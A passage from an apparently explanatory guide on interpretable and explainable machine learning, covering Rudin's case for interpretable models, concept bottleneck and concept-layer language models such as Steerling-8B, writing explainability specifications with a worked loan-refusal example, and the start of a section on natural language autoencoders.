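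*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a similar result about stability between models. When two features are strongly correlated, a developer can often train two equally good models, one relying more on the first feature and the other more on the second. If an explanation ranks the same feature higher for both models, it must be wrong about one of them. A proof-checking program has verified the core of the proof. A developer can keep both stability and faithfulness by ranking the two features as tied, but then the explanation no longer shows which feature the model relies on more. A scientist studying the data may accept the tie, but an auditor needs to know which feature the model relies on more.

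These proofs limit what explanations can show about models that could behave in almost any way. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that users learn little about such a model from common explanations of single outputs, unless they can assume that the model is simple or robust. Evidence for that assumption may therefore be more useful than another explanation method.

For language models, there may be a conflict between legibility and performance. Requiring a model to write reasoning that people can follow can't raise the best accuracy it could achieve in principle, since it could have written the same reasoning without the requirement. The requirement might still cost nothing. The high legibility scores that Emmons and colleagues found on hard questions suggest that legible reasoning and strong performance can go together, but the researchers didn't compare models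 trained with and without pressure to be legible. The direct test would be to train two copies of a model, reward only one of them for legibility as well as accuracy, and measure

cost of legibility = accuracy of the copy rewarded only for accuracy − accuracy of the other copy

A large cost would not prove that the conflict is unavoidable, since a better training method might reduce it.

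## Choosing an interpretable model instead of a separate explanation

A bank can avoid many of these limits by choosing a model whose form restricts how it can behave. If the model is a weighted sum of three features, the effect of income is the same for every applicant, and anyone can read it from the weight.

### The case for changing the model

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Its central argument is that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be an understandable version of that model, and nobody would need the original. A post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong about some inputs. If it is wrong about one case in ten, the user usually can't tell which cases those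 are.

A separate explanation can also mislead when it matches the model's outputs. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had a weight in their model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race itself, only features correlated with it, such as age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model suggested a use of race that didn't exist, which is the opposite error from that of the rules Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students, which hid a model's use of race.

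The central argument proves less than it seems to, because it applies only to explanations that have to stand in for the whole model. An explanation of one decision, such as "One fewer late payment would have led to approval", can be exactly true without describing how the model treats other applicants.

A more practical reason to choose an interpretable model is that people can see what it leaves out and check its calculation for errors. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a defendant who can't see the calculation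 will struggle to find the mistake.

### The cost in accuracy

Rudin rejects the common assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate, at least for data organised into meaningful features such as age or income. One reason is that many different models usually predict about equally well on the same dataset. Researchers call this collection of models the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large, it is likely to contain a model that people can understand.

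This is a reason to look for such a model, not a guarantee that one exists. Looking can also be hard. One approach is to choose the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the list gains another rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. An algorithm called CORELS solved this problem for criminal records from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

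- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

These three rules had error rates similar to COMPAS's. This is good evidence that the courts gain no accuracy from a secret formula with 130 inputs. It is weaker evidence that complex machine learning models add no accuracy, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published the formula.

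Interpretability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results let the team correct the data, which helped much more than changing the algorithm.

Current benchmarks only partly measure how much accuracy users lose by choosing an interpretable model. The January 2026 comparison by Billa and colleagues included no opaque models, so it can't measure that loss, but it did find differences among interpretable models. On 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, additive models (described below) and formulas found by symbolic regression did best, and linear models were among the worst. On 79 datasets with a yes-or-no answer, most methods did about equally well. Choosing a linear model could therefore reduce accuracy a lot when predicting house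 prices but only a little when predicting loan defaults.

Symbolic regression fell behind on the larger datasets, apparently because it kept choosing short formulas when there was enough data to support longer ones. An algorithm that searches for the smallest good decision tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with only slightly lower accuracy, but took about 100 times as long to train. Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues for the comparison with opaque models. That study found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but it looked mainly at additive models.

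A hospital can't learn from an average over many datasets how much accuracy it would lose on its own patients by using an interpretable model. Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. The hospital could then decide whether the difference in accuracy justified using the opaque model.

The Rashomon set is less useful to scientists than to clinics. If two rule lists predict a disease equally well from different symptoms, a clinic can use either one, but a scientist can't tell from them which symptoms matter in the body.

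### Three interpretable models and what they let a reader do

"Use an interpretable model" is still an incomplete instruction, because a model can be transparent in different ways. Besides simulatability, where a person can work through the whole model, Lipton described two other senses of transparency. One is *decomposability*, which requires each input, weight and calculation to have a meaning of its own. This rules out a linear model whose inputs are obscure. Even when the inputs are clear, a weight can mislead because it depends on which other features the model includes. For example, vaccination might appear to raise the risk of flu in a model that leaves out old age, since older people are both more vulnerable and more likely to be vaccinated.

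The other sense, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach the best solution, even on a dataset nobody has seen yet, but they have no such proof for modern neural networks. Such a proof matters to a developer who retrains a model every month, but it wouldn't help a rejected applicant. Billa and colleagues use the same term for a model whose route from input to output can be inspected, so a buyer who asks for algorithmic transparency should say which meaning they intend.

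Three designs show how much the choice matters. The first is a *sparse scoring rule*, which adds up a few whole-number points. In one that Rudin describes, a person gets one point for being 18 to 24, gets another for having at least two prior arrests, and loses one for being 40 or over. Two more items concern past arrests. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, a calculation that a defence lawyer can redo in court. A score of 2 corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years, compared with 50% for a score of 1 and 26.9% for a score of 0. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

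An *additive model* replaces the points with curves:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(late payments) + f₃(credit use)

Each *f* can have any shape, and the reader can plot it. Model B in the previous section, whose score rose with income up to $30,000 and then fell, is an additive model with one curve. Its SHAP value hid the fall, but a plot of the curve would show it. The interpretable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records was also additive, so doctors could find the asthma pattern and correct it without retraining the rest of the model. But few people could add up dozens of curves in their heads, and some versions also include terms for pairs of features, which are harder to read.

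Neither design suits X-rays or text, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. A *concept bottleneck model* uses a neural network to estimate named concepts, then makes its prediction from those estimates, often with a weighted sum. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be "bone spur" and "narrowed joint". A doctor who sees no bone spur can set that estimate to zero and get a new prediction.

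| Model | What a reader can do | What the reader still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse scoring rule | Calculate the output by hand and check the data behind it | Whether the items are causes |
| Additive model | Inspect and edit the effect of one feature at a time | The whole model at once, if it has many curves |
| Concept bottleneck | Check and correct the concepts behind a prediction | How the network estimated each concept |

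### When the labels are wrong

The last row of the table involves a further problem, which researchers call *concept leakage*. Suppose images from one hospital's scanner tend to show worse arthritis. Because training rewards accurate predictions, the network may learn to report a slightly higher value for "bone spur" on images from that scanner. The value then carries information about the scanner as well as the bone. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated concept leakage in 2021.

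Interventions don't necessarily reveal leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The model's explanation can correctly predict the effect of changing the concept's value even though the label is incomplete. One remedy is to train the final step on human-supplied concept labels, so that it never learns to use the extra information in the network's estimates.

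Named components can mislead in the same way. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) discusses models that answer a question by chaining small networks with names such as "find" and "filter". The chain is easy to read, but each network is opaque, and its name is little guarantee of what it does.

Readers may not understand a model's labels even when the labels are accurate. Sokol and Vogt argued in 2023 that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension, and that models built around the structure of a field require technical and domain expertise to understand. A cardiologist, for example, may understand a heart-risk model that the patient does not. The patient would then need a separate explanation, even though the model is interpretable.

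### Training a model so that its explanations can be tested

Organisations that need a language model usually start from one somebody else trained, and few have the expertise to design an interpretable replacement. Madsen and colleagues accept this objection to interpretable models, but they think post-hoc methods have failed too many tests. One of their proposals is to keep the model's architecture but train the model so that people can measure how faithful an explanation is.

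For explanations that highlight words, this means training the model on texts with random words masked, as Hase and colleagues proposed. Madsen and colleagues add that a search algorithm can then try many sets of words and keep the one that scores best on a deletion test. The search is hard because even 20 words have about a million possible subsets. It also finds only the best explanation by one measure, and a good deletion score doesn't show how the model combined the words.

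### An interpretable language model with eight billion parameters

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, applies this idea from the start of training. Its definition of faithfulness, mentioned earlier, has two conditions. *Agreement* means that the explanation predicts an intervention's effect to within a tolerance, and *validity* means that training prepared the model for that intervention. An explanation that correctly predicts the effect of deleting a word would still lack validity if the model was never trained on text with a word missing.

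The company's model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked words. Because its training included masks, masking a word to test its importance is a valid intervention. The method Steerling uses to score input words is less clearly valid. It is a version of Integrated Gradients that moves gradually from a mask to the real word, and training did not include the blends in between.

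For concepts, Guide Labs inserted a layer just before the output. It splits the model's internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and a remainder. The score for each possible next word splits in the same way:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose the score for "goal" is 3, of which the concept "football" contributes 1.5. Removing that contribution lowers the score by exactly 1.5, so agreement is perfect. But the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the sum would be correct even if the concepts were meaningless. The training has to make them meaningful, and it does so in several ways:

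- An automatic annotator labelled about 11 billion passages with 33,732 concepts, and training penalised the model for missing them.
- Early in training, the correct concepts often replaced the model's own estimates, which limits leakage.
- A penalty discouraged the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones.
- Training randomly removed the remainder, so that the model would rely on it less.

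After these steps and further training to follow instructions, concepts accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so it doesn't show how much of an answer a reader could understand. A language model compared the concepts' names with the words they most promoted and rated the match 3.8 out of 5 on average. This test would not detect that a "sports" concept also responded to gender. The measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training.

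Validity mattered in practice when Guide Labs tried to steer the model by adding concepts to its internal state. After the main training run, steering failed for roughly a third of the concepts, however strongly the team added them. That training had not included such additions. After extra training that did, steering scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of fluency and how clearly the concept appeared. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 with the earlier version of the model.

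The exact breakdown also covers only the last step. It shows that "football" raised the score for "goal", but not how the rest of the network detected that the text was about football. Guide Labs says that it doesn't claim to have made the whole model understandable.

### What the concept layer costs

The best evidence on how much prediction error the concept layer adds comes from pairs of smaller models, with and without the layer, trained over a thousandfold range of computing power. As computing power increased, the concept models' error fell slightly faster than that of the ordinary models, so the added error didn't grow with scale in these experiments. The concept models' faster improvement is probably exaggerated, because the layer made up about 89% of the smallest models' parameters, compared with 4% of Steerling's.

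*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares the full-size Steerling model with other developers' models of similar size. The averages below are over the models in each comparison.

| Stage of training | Steerling-8B | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.8 |
| After instruction training, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 |

The base versions of the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and their data and designs also differed, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the performance lost to interpretability. They are also older and far behind the best systems of late 2026. Nobody can tell from this comparison how much performance a leading model would lose with a concept layer.

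In a smaller experiment, requiring a complete explanation made the model less accurate. Guide Labs removed the remainder from a model with about a billion parameters, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts. Accuracy on a four-option common-sense test fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance, and the company kept the remainder.

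To make the computation itself easier to follow, OpenAI researchers trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They could then trace how a model completed simple tasks. To close a quotation in computer code, for example, one model detected the opening mark, recorded whether it was single or double, and copied that information to the end of the text. The connections they traced are the model's own, so they show the steps that Steerling's concept layer leaves out.

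This approach had much greater drawbacks. Making the weights sparser reduced the models' abilities, and the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than Steerling's eight billion parameters. A scientist studying how a network performs a simple task would learn more from the sparse model. A company that wants to see and adjust the topics influencing a chatbot's answers would do better with a concept layer, if it tests whether the labels accurately describe the concepts.

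## From a purpose to a specification and a method

The scientist and the company would choose different models because each already knows what the explanation is for. Most projects begin with a vaguer request, such as to make a model "transparent". A *specification* replaces that request with a written statement of the purpose, audience, desiderata, tests and pass marks, which people write before they choose a method.

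The shortest specification states whom a system must be explainable to, in what context, and with respect to what. These three parts come from *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which sets out requirements for systems that explain themselves. "The loan model must be explainable" omits all three. A complete version would be "The loan model must be explainable to refused applicants, in the refusal letter, with respect to what they could change." This rules out some methods, but it doesn't specify how to check whether the letter works.

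Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, therefore also ask that a requirement state the explanation's form, its level of detail and the criteria for accepting it. They built a tool in which a language model drafts such a requirement, checks it against ten quality properties and revises it. Six engineers wrote requirements 23.5% faster with the tool, and 18 software developers saw no clear difference in quality between those requirements and ones written by hand. Nobody tested whether either set of requirements led to explanations that helped a user.

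### Working backwards from the reader

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) proposes three criteria for judging an explanation. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model represents the data, and *descriptive accuracy*, which is close to faithfulness, is how well the explanation represents the model. An explanation can go wrong if either is low. *Relevancy* is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different account of the same genetic model, though the accounts should be consistent with one another.

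Relevancy helps determine how to trade predictive accuracy against descriptive accuracy. Someone checking a model for unfairness needs descriptive accuracy most, because she has to know what this model does even if another would predict better. An engineer who studies a model only to find better input features cares about the resulting predictions. Murdoch and colleagues add that an average can hide poor predictive accuracy, for example when errors are much more common for one class of cases. They also warn against interpreting a model that changes dramatically when trained on slightly less data.

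This is a useful first classification, but it gives no test for "insight". A reader can also draw a false conclusion when both accuracies are high, as someone might have done from the asthma rule.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps between an explanation and the reader's satisfaction. A method produces information, the information changes someone's understanding of the system, and that understanding helps to satisfy a desideratum. Circumstances affect each step. A detailed explanation that helps an expert with an hour to spare may be useless to the same expert under time pressure.

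To choose a method, a team works backward from its purpose. Suppose hiring managers want a fair selection system. The team first settles what the managers mean by fair, then what they would have to understand to judge whether the system is fair. Perhaps they need to know how the system treats comparable men and women. That determines what information the method must produce, and the team looks for a method only once it knows this.

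The most useful part of this account is its distinction between two ways of satisfying a desideratum. A system *substantially* satisfies the desideratum of fairness if it is fair, and *epistemically* satisfies it if the person can tell whether it is fair. Explanations mainly help with the second. If a study finds that the managers can correctly judge the system's fairness and that the system is unfair, the explanation has worked, and the developers have to change the system. If the managers can't judge its fairness, the team goes back along the path to find out whether the managers misunderstood the information or never received the right information.

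Little evidence supports the last step of the path, from understanding to satisfaction. Langer and colleagues collected 29 desiderata from more than 100 publications, most of which only asserted that explanations would help. Better understanding can also make a desideratum harder to satisfy. In an earlier experiment by Langer and others, extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but less acceptable. A regulator might welcome that result and the company using the system might not, so a specification has to state whose desideratum comes first.

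### Ranking the required properties

Even for one reader, an explanation can rarely have every good property at once. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts and 32 members of the public to rate the importance of 12 properties from 1 to 5. Each expert considered one of five applications, including loan decisions, and the public considered an investment adviser. Everyone rated the properties separately for several uses of an explanation. The table gives the three properties with the highest average ratings for each use.

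| What the explanation is for | Highest-rated properties |
|---|---|
| Improving the model (experts only) | Faithfulness 4.61, stability 4.27, showing uncertainty 4.24 |
| Judging what the system can do | Ease of understanding, showing uncertainty and openness about limits, all 4.24 |
| Making a decision with its help | Showing uncertainty 4.31, openness about limits 4.24, faithfulness 4.22 |
| Adjusting how it behaves | Openness about limits 4.46, showing uncertainty 4.34, faithfulness 4.31 |
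| Learning about the subject | Stability 4.27, faithfulness 4.24, ease of understanding 4.19 |
| Auditing the model | Faithfulness 4.66, openness about limits 4.36, completeness 4.28 |

"Openness about limits" means that the explanation includes its weaknesses, such as the conditions under which it holds. People rated this highly for every use, although few methods offer it. The experts' ranking depended on what the explanation was for but did not clearly depend on the application, which suggests that a bank and a hospital could start from similar lists for an audit. But with only about seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed a difference.

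These are opinions about imagined situations, and the meal experiments described earlier showed that people's preferences can be poor predictors of their performance. A ranking like this is a starting point for a specification, to be revised after testing.

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. A team would score each method on every property, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. This can give a bad answer, because a high score on one property makes up for a low score on another. For auditing, the weights are 4.66 for faithfulness and 3.60 for ease of understanding. If method A scores 0.5 out of 1 for faithfulness and 1 for ease of understanding, and method B scores 0.9 and 0.4, then A gets the higher total on these two properties, 5.93 to 5.63, even though it is much less faithful.

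- Method A: 4.66 × 0.5 + 3.60 × 1 = 5.93
- Method B: 4.66 × 0.9 + 3.60 × 0.4 = 5.63

Summing the scores favours Method A for an audit, even though it is far less faithful. The auditor can avoid this by setting a minimum score for faithfulness. If the minimum is 0.8, Method A fails, however readable it is. The order of priority then matters only among the methods that pass.

### Which desiderata depend on which

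In *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026) argue that some desiderata only make sense once others are in place, and that nobody can satisfy all of them at once. Lists of desiderata often put faithfulness, trust, fairness and legal compliance side by side, as if developers could work on them in any order. The paper's procedure starts by sorting each desideratum along three axes.

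| Axis | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What does it constrain? | The AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, people, or institutions |
| Functional role | What is it for? | Knowledge, action, protection from harm, people's experience, or moral and legal justification |
| Mode of justification | On what grounds should anyone accept it? | A measurable property, usefulness for some end, an ethical or social value, or a higher rule about which requirements take precedence |

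Fairness is an example of how this sorting helps. Its main target is the AI system, so a team that finds unfairness has to change the model rather than redesign the explanation screen. Its main role is to protect against harm. Its justification is of the last kind, because some formal definitions of fairness are incompatible and measurement can't settle which one to use, so someone with the authority to choose has to decide.

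Experts next draw a diagram, starting from the one or two desiderata they ultimately care about and working back to what those require. An arrow from one desideratum to another means the first must hold before anyone can sensibly pursue the second. The arrows are looser than logical or causal claims, and the experts revise them until everyone agrees.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They want explanations to help a person reject malicious inputs and correct the system's errors. They take two desiderata as the end points: *responsibility* and *performance*. An overseer can be responsible only if she knows enough about the situation, has the power to affect the outcome, keeps control over her own actions and has intentions that suit the role. Explanations can contribute if they suit the context, make sense to her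 and arrive in time for her to act. Working back from there produces a diagram of 17 desiderata. One chain in it runs

stable explanations → robust AI system → security and safety → performance

The third step is to check which parts of the diagram people can already achieve. Zhang and colleagues ask whether each desideratum has a clear definition, whether anyone has expressed it formally, whether an algorithm can achieve it, and whether there is a way to measure success. Three of their judgements are below. "Chronology" is a preference for explanations that cite more recent causes.

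| Desideratum | Clear definition | Formal version | Working algorithm | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chronology | Yes | Yes | Underdeveloped | Yes |
| Understandability | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

A desideratum that passes all four, like faithfulness, is *operationalizable*. One that needs something new, like the other two, is *mechanism-dependent*. Responsibility and performance are *downstream* because they can be addressed only after the others.

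The last step is to turn the gaps into research tasks. For chronology, researchers need to build explanations that preserve the order of causes. For understandability, they need to design interfaces and test them on people. Another task arises because some items are achievable separately but conflict with each other. Most of the desiderata in the diagram rely on feature attributions, but concept-based explanations are better at suggesting what the overseer should do, so researchers need a way to combine the two.

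The procedure is good at preventing the common mistake of expecting an explanation to provide what only a better model or a new rule could. It is less successful at its stated aim of producing tasks that researchers can benchmark. One of its six results, "Investigate how explanations can improve security and safety", has no measure or pass mark.

Some of the judgements are also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues count faithfulness as achievable because tests for it exist, but those tests often disagree. The chain above begins with stable explanations, but a developer can test a system's robustness by altering its inputs, without explaining anything.

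Zhang and colleagues admit that the sorting and the diagrams rest on expert judgement, that other experts could draw them differently, and that nobody has validated them on a large scale. They suggest studies in which more experts draw and label the dependencies. Since experts could agree on an arrow and still be wrong, a stronger test would be to deliberately worsen the desideratum at the start of the arrow and check whether the one it points to also gets worse. Some arrows would probably hold for one purpose and not for another, since faithfulness matters less when people can check the answer themselves.

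### Matching a method to the question

A purpose has to be narrow before it can guide the choice of method. A developer who wants to "debug" an X-ray model can't choose a tool, because there are many kinds of bug. She could instead ask whether the model relies on the hospital tag in the corner of the image, and test this by pasting the tag onto other images. If that doesn't settle the question, she can list the explanation methods that address it and check what each one calculates.

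She then needs to know whether the explanation is accurate about the model, and whether people using it find the fault. She can first test the explanation with a program instead of people, such as one that raises an alarm whenever the tag receives more than a tenth of the total attribution. If the program finds planted faults and her colleagues don't, the explanation contains the information and the problem is how people see or use it. If the program fails, its rule may be poor or the explanation may lack the information, and an experiment on people would probably be a waste of money.

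All this assumes that a suitable method exists. In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) propose that users say what kind of explanation they want before anyone considers the available methods. They borrow from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who treated an explanation as an answer to "Why this rather than that?", where the context determines what sort of reason counts. A chemist may want to know which part of a molecule led to its classification. A forensic expert may want arguments for and against a conclusion. The designer then has to build a method that supplies such reasons, or show that no method can because the information is missing or the computation would take too long. Naik and Turán expect this to work in science, medicine and forensics, where users have a rough idea of what an explanation should look like. Someone refused a loan may have no such idea, so the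 bank would have to start from what she needs to do.

### One refusal, three readers

The example below is illustrative, and the bank, its figures and its pass marks are invented. The model is the one used earlier to illustrate recourse, with an extra rule about how long applicants have lived at their address:

score = income in thousands of dollars − 10 × late payments − ½ × percentage of credit limit in use − 10 if the applicant has lived at her address for less than two years

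The cut-off is still 0. An applicant earns $40,000, has two late payments on record, owes $2,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit and moved 18 months ago. Her score is 40 − 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, so the model's output is a refusal.

The applicant, a *validator* and the loan officer each need an explanation. The validator checks the bank's models and wants to know whether this one discriminates indirectly, which means that a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. The loan officer can uphold the refusal or send the file for a full review.

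| | Applicant | Validator | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Reapply, correct a record, contest the refusal or give up | Let the bank keep the model or require a change | Uphold this refusal or send it for review |
| Exact question | What could I change within a year that would get me approved, and what data did the model use? | Does any rule widen the gap in approval rates between ethnic groups, and by how much? | Is anything in this file wrong or missing that could change the result? |
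| Required properties, most important first | True of the model; possible for her; still valid when she acts; easy to understand | Faithful across all applicants; open about its limits; complete; easy to understand | Easy to check against records; clear about uncertainty; quick to read; faithful |
| Test | Run every suggested change through the model; ask 50 refused applicants what they could do next | Give the validator 20 test models, 10 of which contain a rule that disadvantages one group | Give officers 200 past refusals, 50 of which contain a mistake, with and without the explanation |
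| Pass mark | Every change leads to approval; 45 of the 50 people name a correct step | At least 9 of the 10 rules found, with no more than 1 false alarm | At least 20 of the 50 mistakes caught, up from 10, with no more needless reviews |
| Harm if it is wrong | She repays $1,000 and the bank refuses her again | The bank goes on refusing a group unfairly, or drops a harmless rule | A mistaken refusal stands, or a sound one takes up a reviewer's time |
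| Method chosen | Counterfactual explanation limited to changes she can make, with a list of her data | Rerun past applications with one rule switched off and compare the groups | Links to the records behind the score, with an error rate for similar refusals |
| Method ruled out | Shapley values | Changing only the applicant's ethnicity | A fluent paragraph defending the refusal |

The applicant's letter would list the four facts the model used and ask her to report any mistake. It would tell her that the bank will approve the same application if she repays $1,000 of her card debt, or once she has lived at her address for two years. Either change is worth ten points. The bank would promise to honour this offer for nine months, which covers the six months she may have to wait.

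Shapley values would have misled her. Suppose the average applicant earns $50,000, has one late payment and uses 40% of the credit limit, and 30% of applicants moved within the last two years. The average score is then 17, and hers is 27 points lower. In a model like this one, each feature's share of that difference is its weight times her distance from the average:

| Income | Late payments | Credit use | Recent move | Total |
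|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | 0 | −7 | −27 |

Credit use gets zero because hers is exactly average, yet it is the one thing she could change this week.

The validator starts from the same refusal and sees that the applicant would have scored 0 without the address rule. One case can't show whether the rule harms a group, so she takes past applications from 1,000 people in an ethnic minority and 1,000 in the majority.

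| | Minority approved | Majority approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as it is | 54% | 70% | 16 points |
| Address rule switched off | 64% | 73% | 9 points |

Switching off the rule closes seven points of the 16-point gap. She repeats this for each of the other features. The separate reductions may not add up to 16, because whether a change alters an applicant's outcome depends on how close that applicant is to the cut-off. Her report also has to state how many applicants' ethnicity the bank doesn't know. She would have learned nothing from changing only a person's ethnicity, because the model never receives that information. Its output would never change, so every model that discriminates indirectly would pass the test.

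Langer and colleagues' distinction is useful here. The explanation passes if the validator can find such rules, even if the model then fails. No explanation of the model can settle whether seven points is acceptable, because that depends on how well the rule predicts default and on the law.

The loan officer sees that the score is ten points below the cut-off and that full reviews found a mistake in 30% of refusals this close to it. Each late payment links to the lender's record. If one of the records belongs to someone with a similar name, the officer can spot the mistake, and the corrected score would be 0. Faithfulness comes last on the officer's list because the record itself shows whether there is a mistake.

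The officer's test needs correct answers to score against. The bank can't use repayment because it never lent these people the money, so experienced staff review all 200 files in full beforehand. The bank rules out a written defence of the refusal because, in the student dropout experiment, text persuaded people new to AI almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

Each explanation is accurate, but it would fail the other two readers. The validator can't use the applicant's letter, because it would be the same whether the address rule fell on all groups equally or mainly on one. The letter wouldn't help the officer much either, because it is written as if the records were correct and leaves the applicant to find any mistakes. The applicant couldn't use the validator's table to work out what to do, and the officer couldn't use it to find mistaken refusals. The officer's screen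 shows a 30% chance of a mistake, but not how the applicant could get approved. That figure wouldn't help the validator either, because it covers only mistakes in files, and a rule can disadvantage a group even when every file is correct.

A bank could not write one explanation that passes everybody's test. If it combined all three explanations in a single document, the officer would have to read past group statistics to find a late payment, and the document would fail the requirement to be quick to read.

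### Where specifications go wrong

Many specifications fail at the first line, which states the purpose so vaguely that nobody could tell whether the project had achieved it. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, watched eight practitioners at the truck maker Daimler Truck write explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions they drifted towards performance and other properties they knew how to measure. They then struggled to make their explainability requirements testable, and when they checked the results, they often discussed the wording instead of whether the explanations would help anyone. These are early findings from one company, but they show how vagueness at the start can persist through every later step.

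"Increase applicants' trust" would have been that kind of purpose for the bank. Trying to fill in the row for the decision exposes the problem early, because nobody can say what an applicant would do differently.

A specification can also begin with a good measure that later stops serving its purpose. The 30% figure on the officer's screen came from full reviews. Suppose the bank later saves money by updating the figure using only the mistakes that officers catch. If officers catch 40% of the mistakes, the figure falls to 12%, although the model is no better. Refusals now look safer than they are, so officers check fewer of them, and the figure falls again. The bank can prevent this by continuing to review a random sample of refusals in full, whatever the officers decide.

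The most avoidable failure is not asking the audience. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, members of the public rated explanations that suit their own needs and preferences 3.88 on average, while experts rated them 3.14, so a team of experts might have left that property out. The survey's six uses also do not include contesting or reversing a refusal, so the bank could not have taken its applicant's priorities from the survey.

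How a team asks also matters. People tend to say yes when offered an explanation because they see no reason to refuse, and Obaidi and colleagues warn that this distorts the answers. They describe an earlier industrial study that found more needs, and more varied ones, when participants spoke freely before seeing a list of categories. Interviews yielded the most distinct needs for the time spent, while surveys collected more needs in total but with more repetition.

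Some requests call for a change to the system. Obaidi and colleagues count this as one of three possible responses, along with replying to the user and adding an explanation to the product. If applicants keep asking why the bank cares how long they have lived at an address, the bank should reconsider the rule before it rewrites the letter.

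## Natural language autoencoders: one method, several goals

The bank could give each reader a separate test because people wrote and marked the tests. A model that learns to write explanations needs a score that a computer can calculate millions of times, and such a score may measure only one of the things users need. An example is the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes a language model's internal states in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the method at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

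### How the method works

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. This list is called an *activation*. An NLA uses two more models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives one activation, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
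2. The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make smaller errors. The model under study doesn't change.

The score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

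If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's average error is 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why the explanations are readable

Text can score well without being readable, or even being about the activation. In some early training runs, the verbalizer's output became garbled while the FVE went up.

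Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training began. An NLA's explanations start as imitations of Claude's guesses, which mostly describe the text.

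During the main training, a penalty keeps the explanations fluent. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the penalty grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it would have made just after the warm start.

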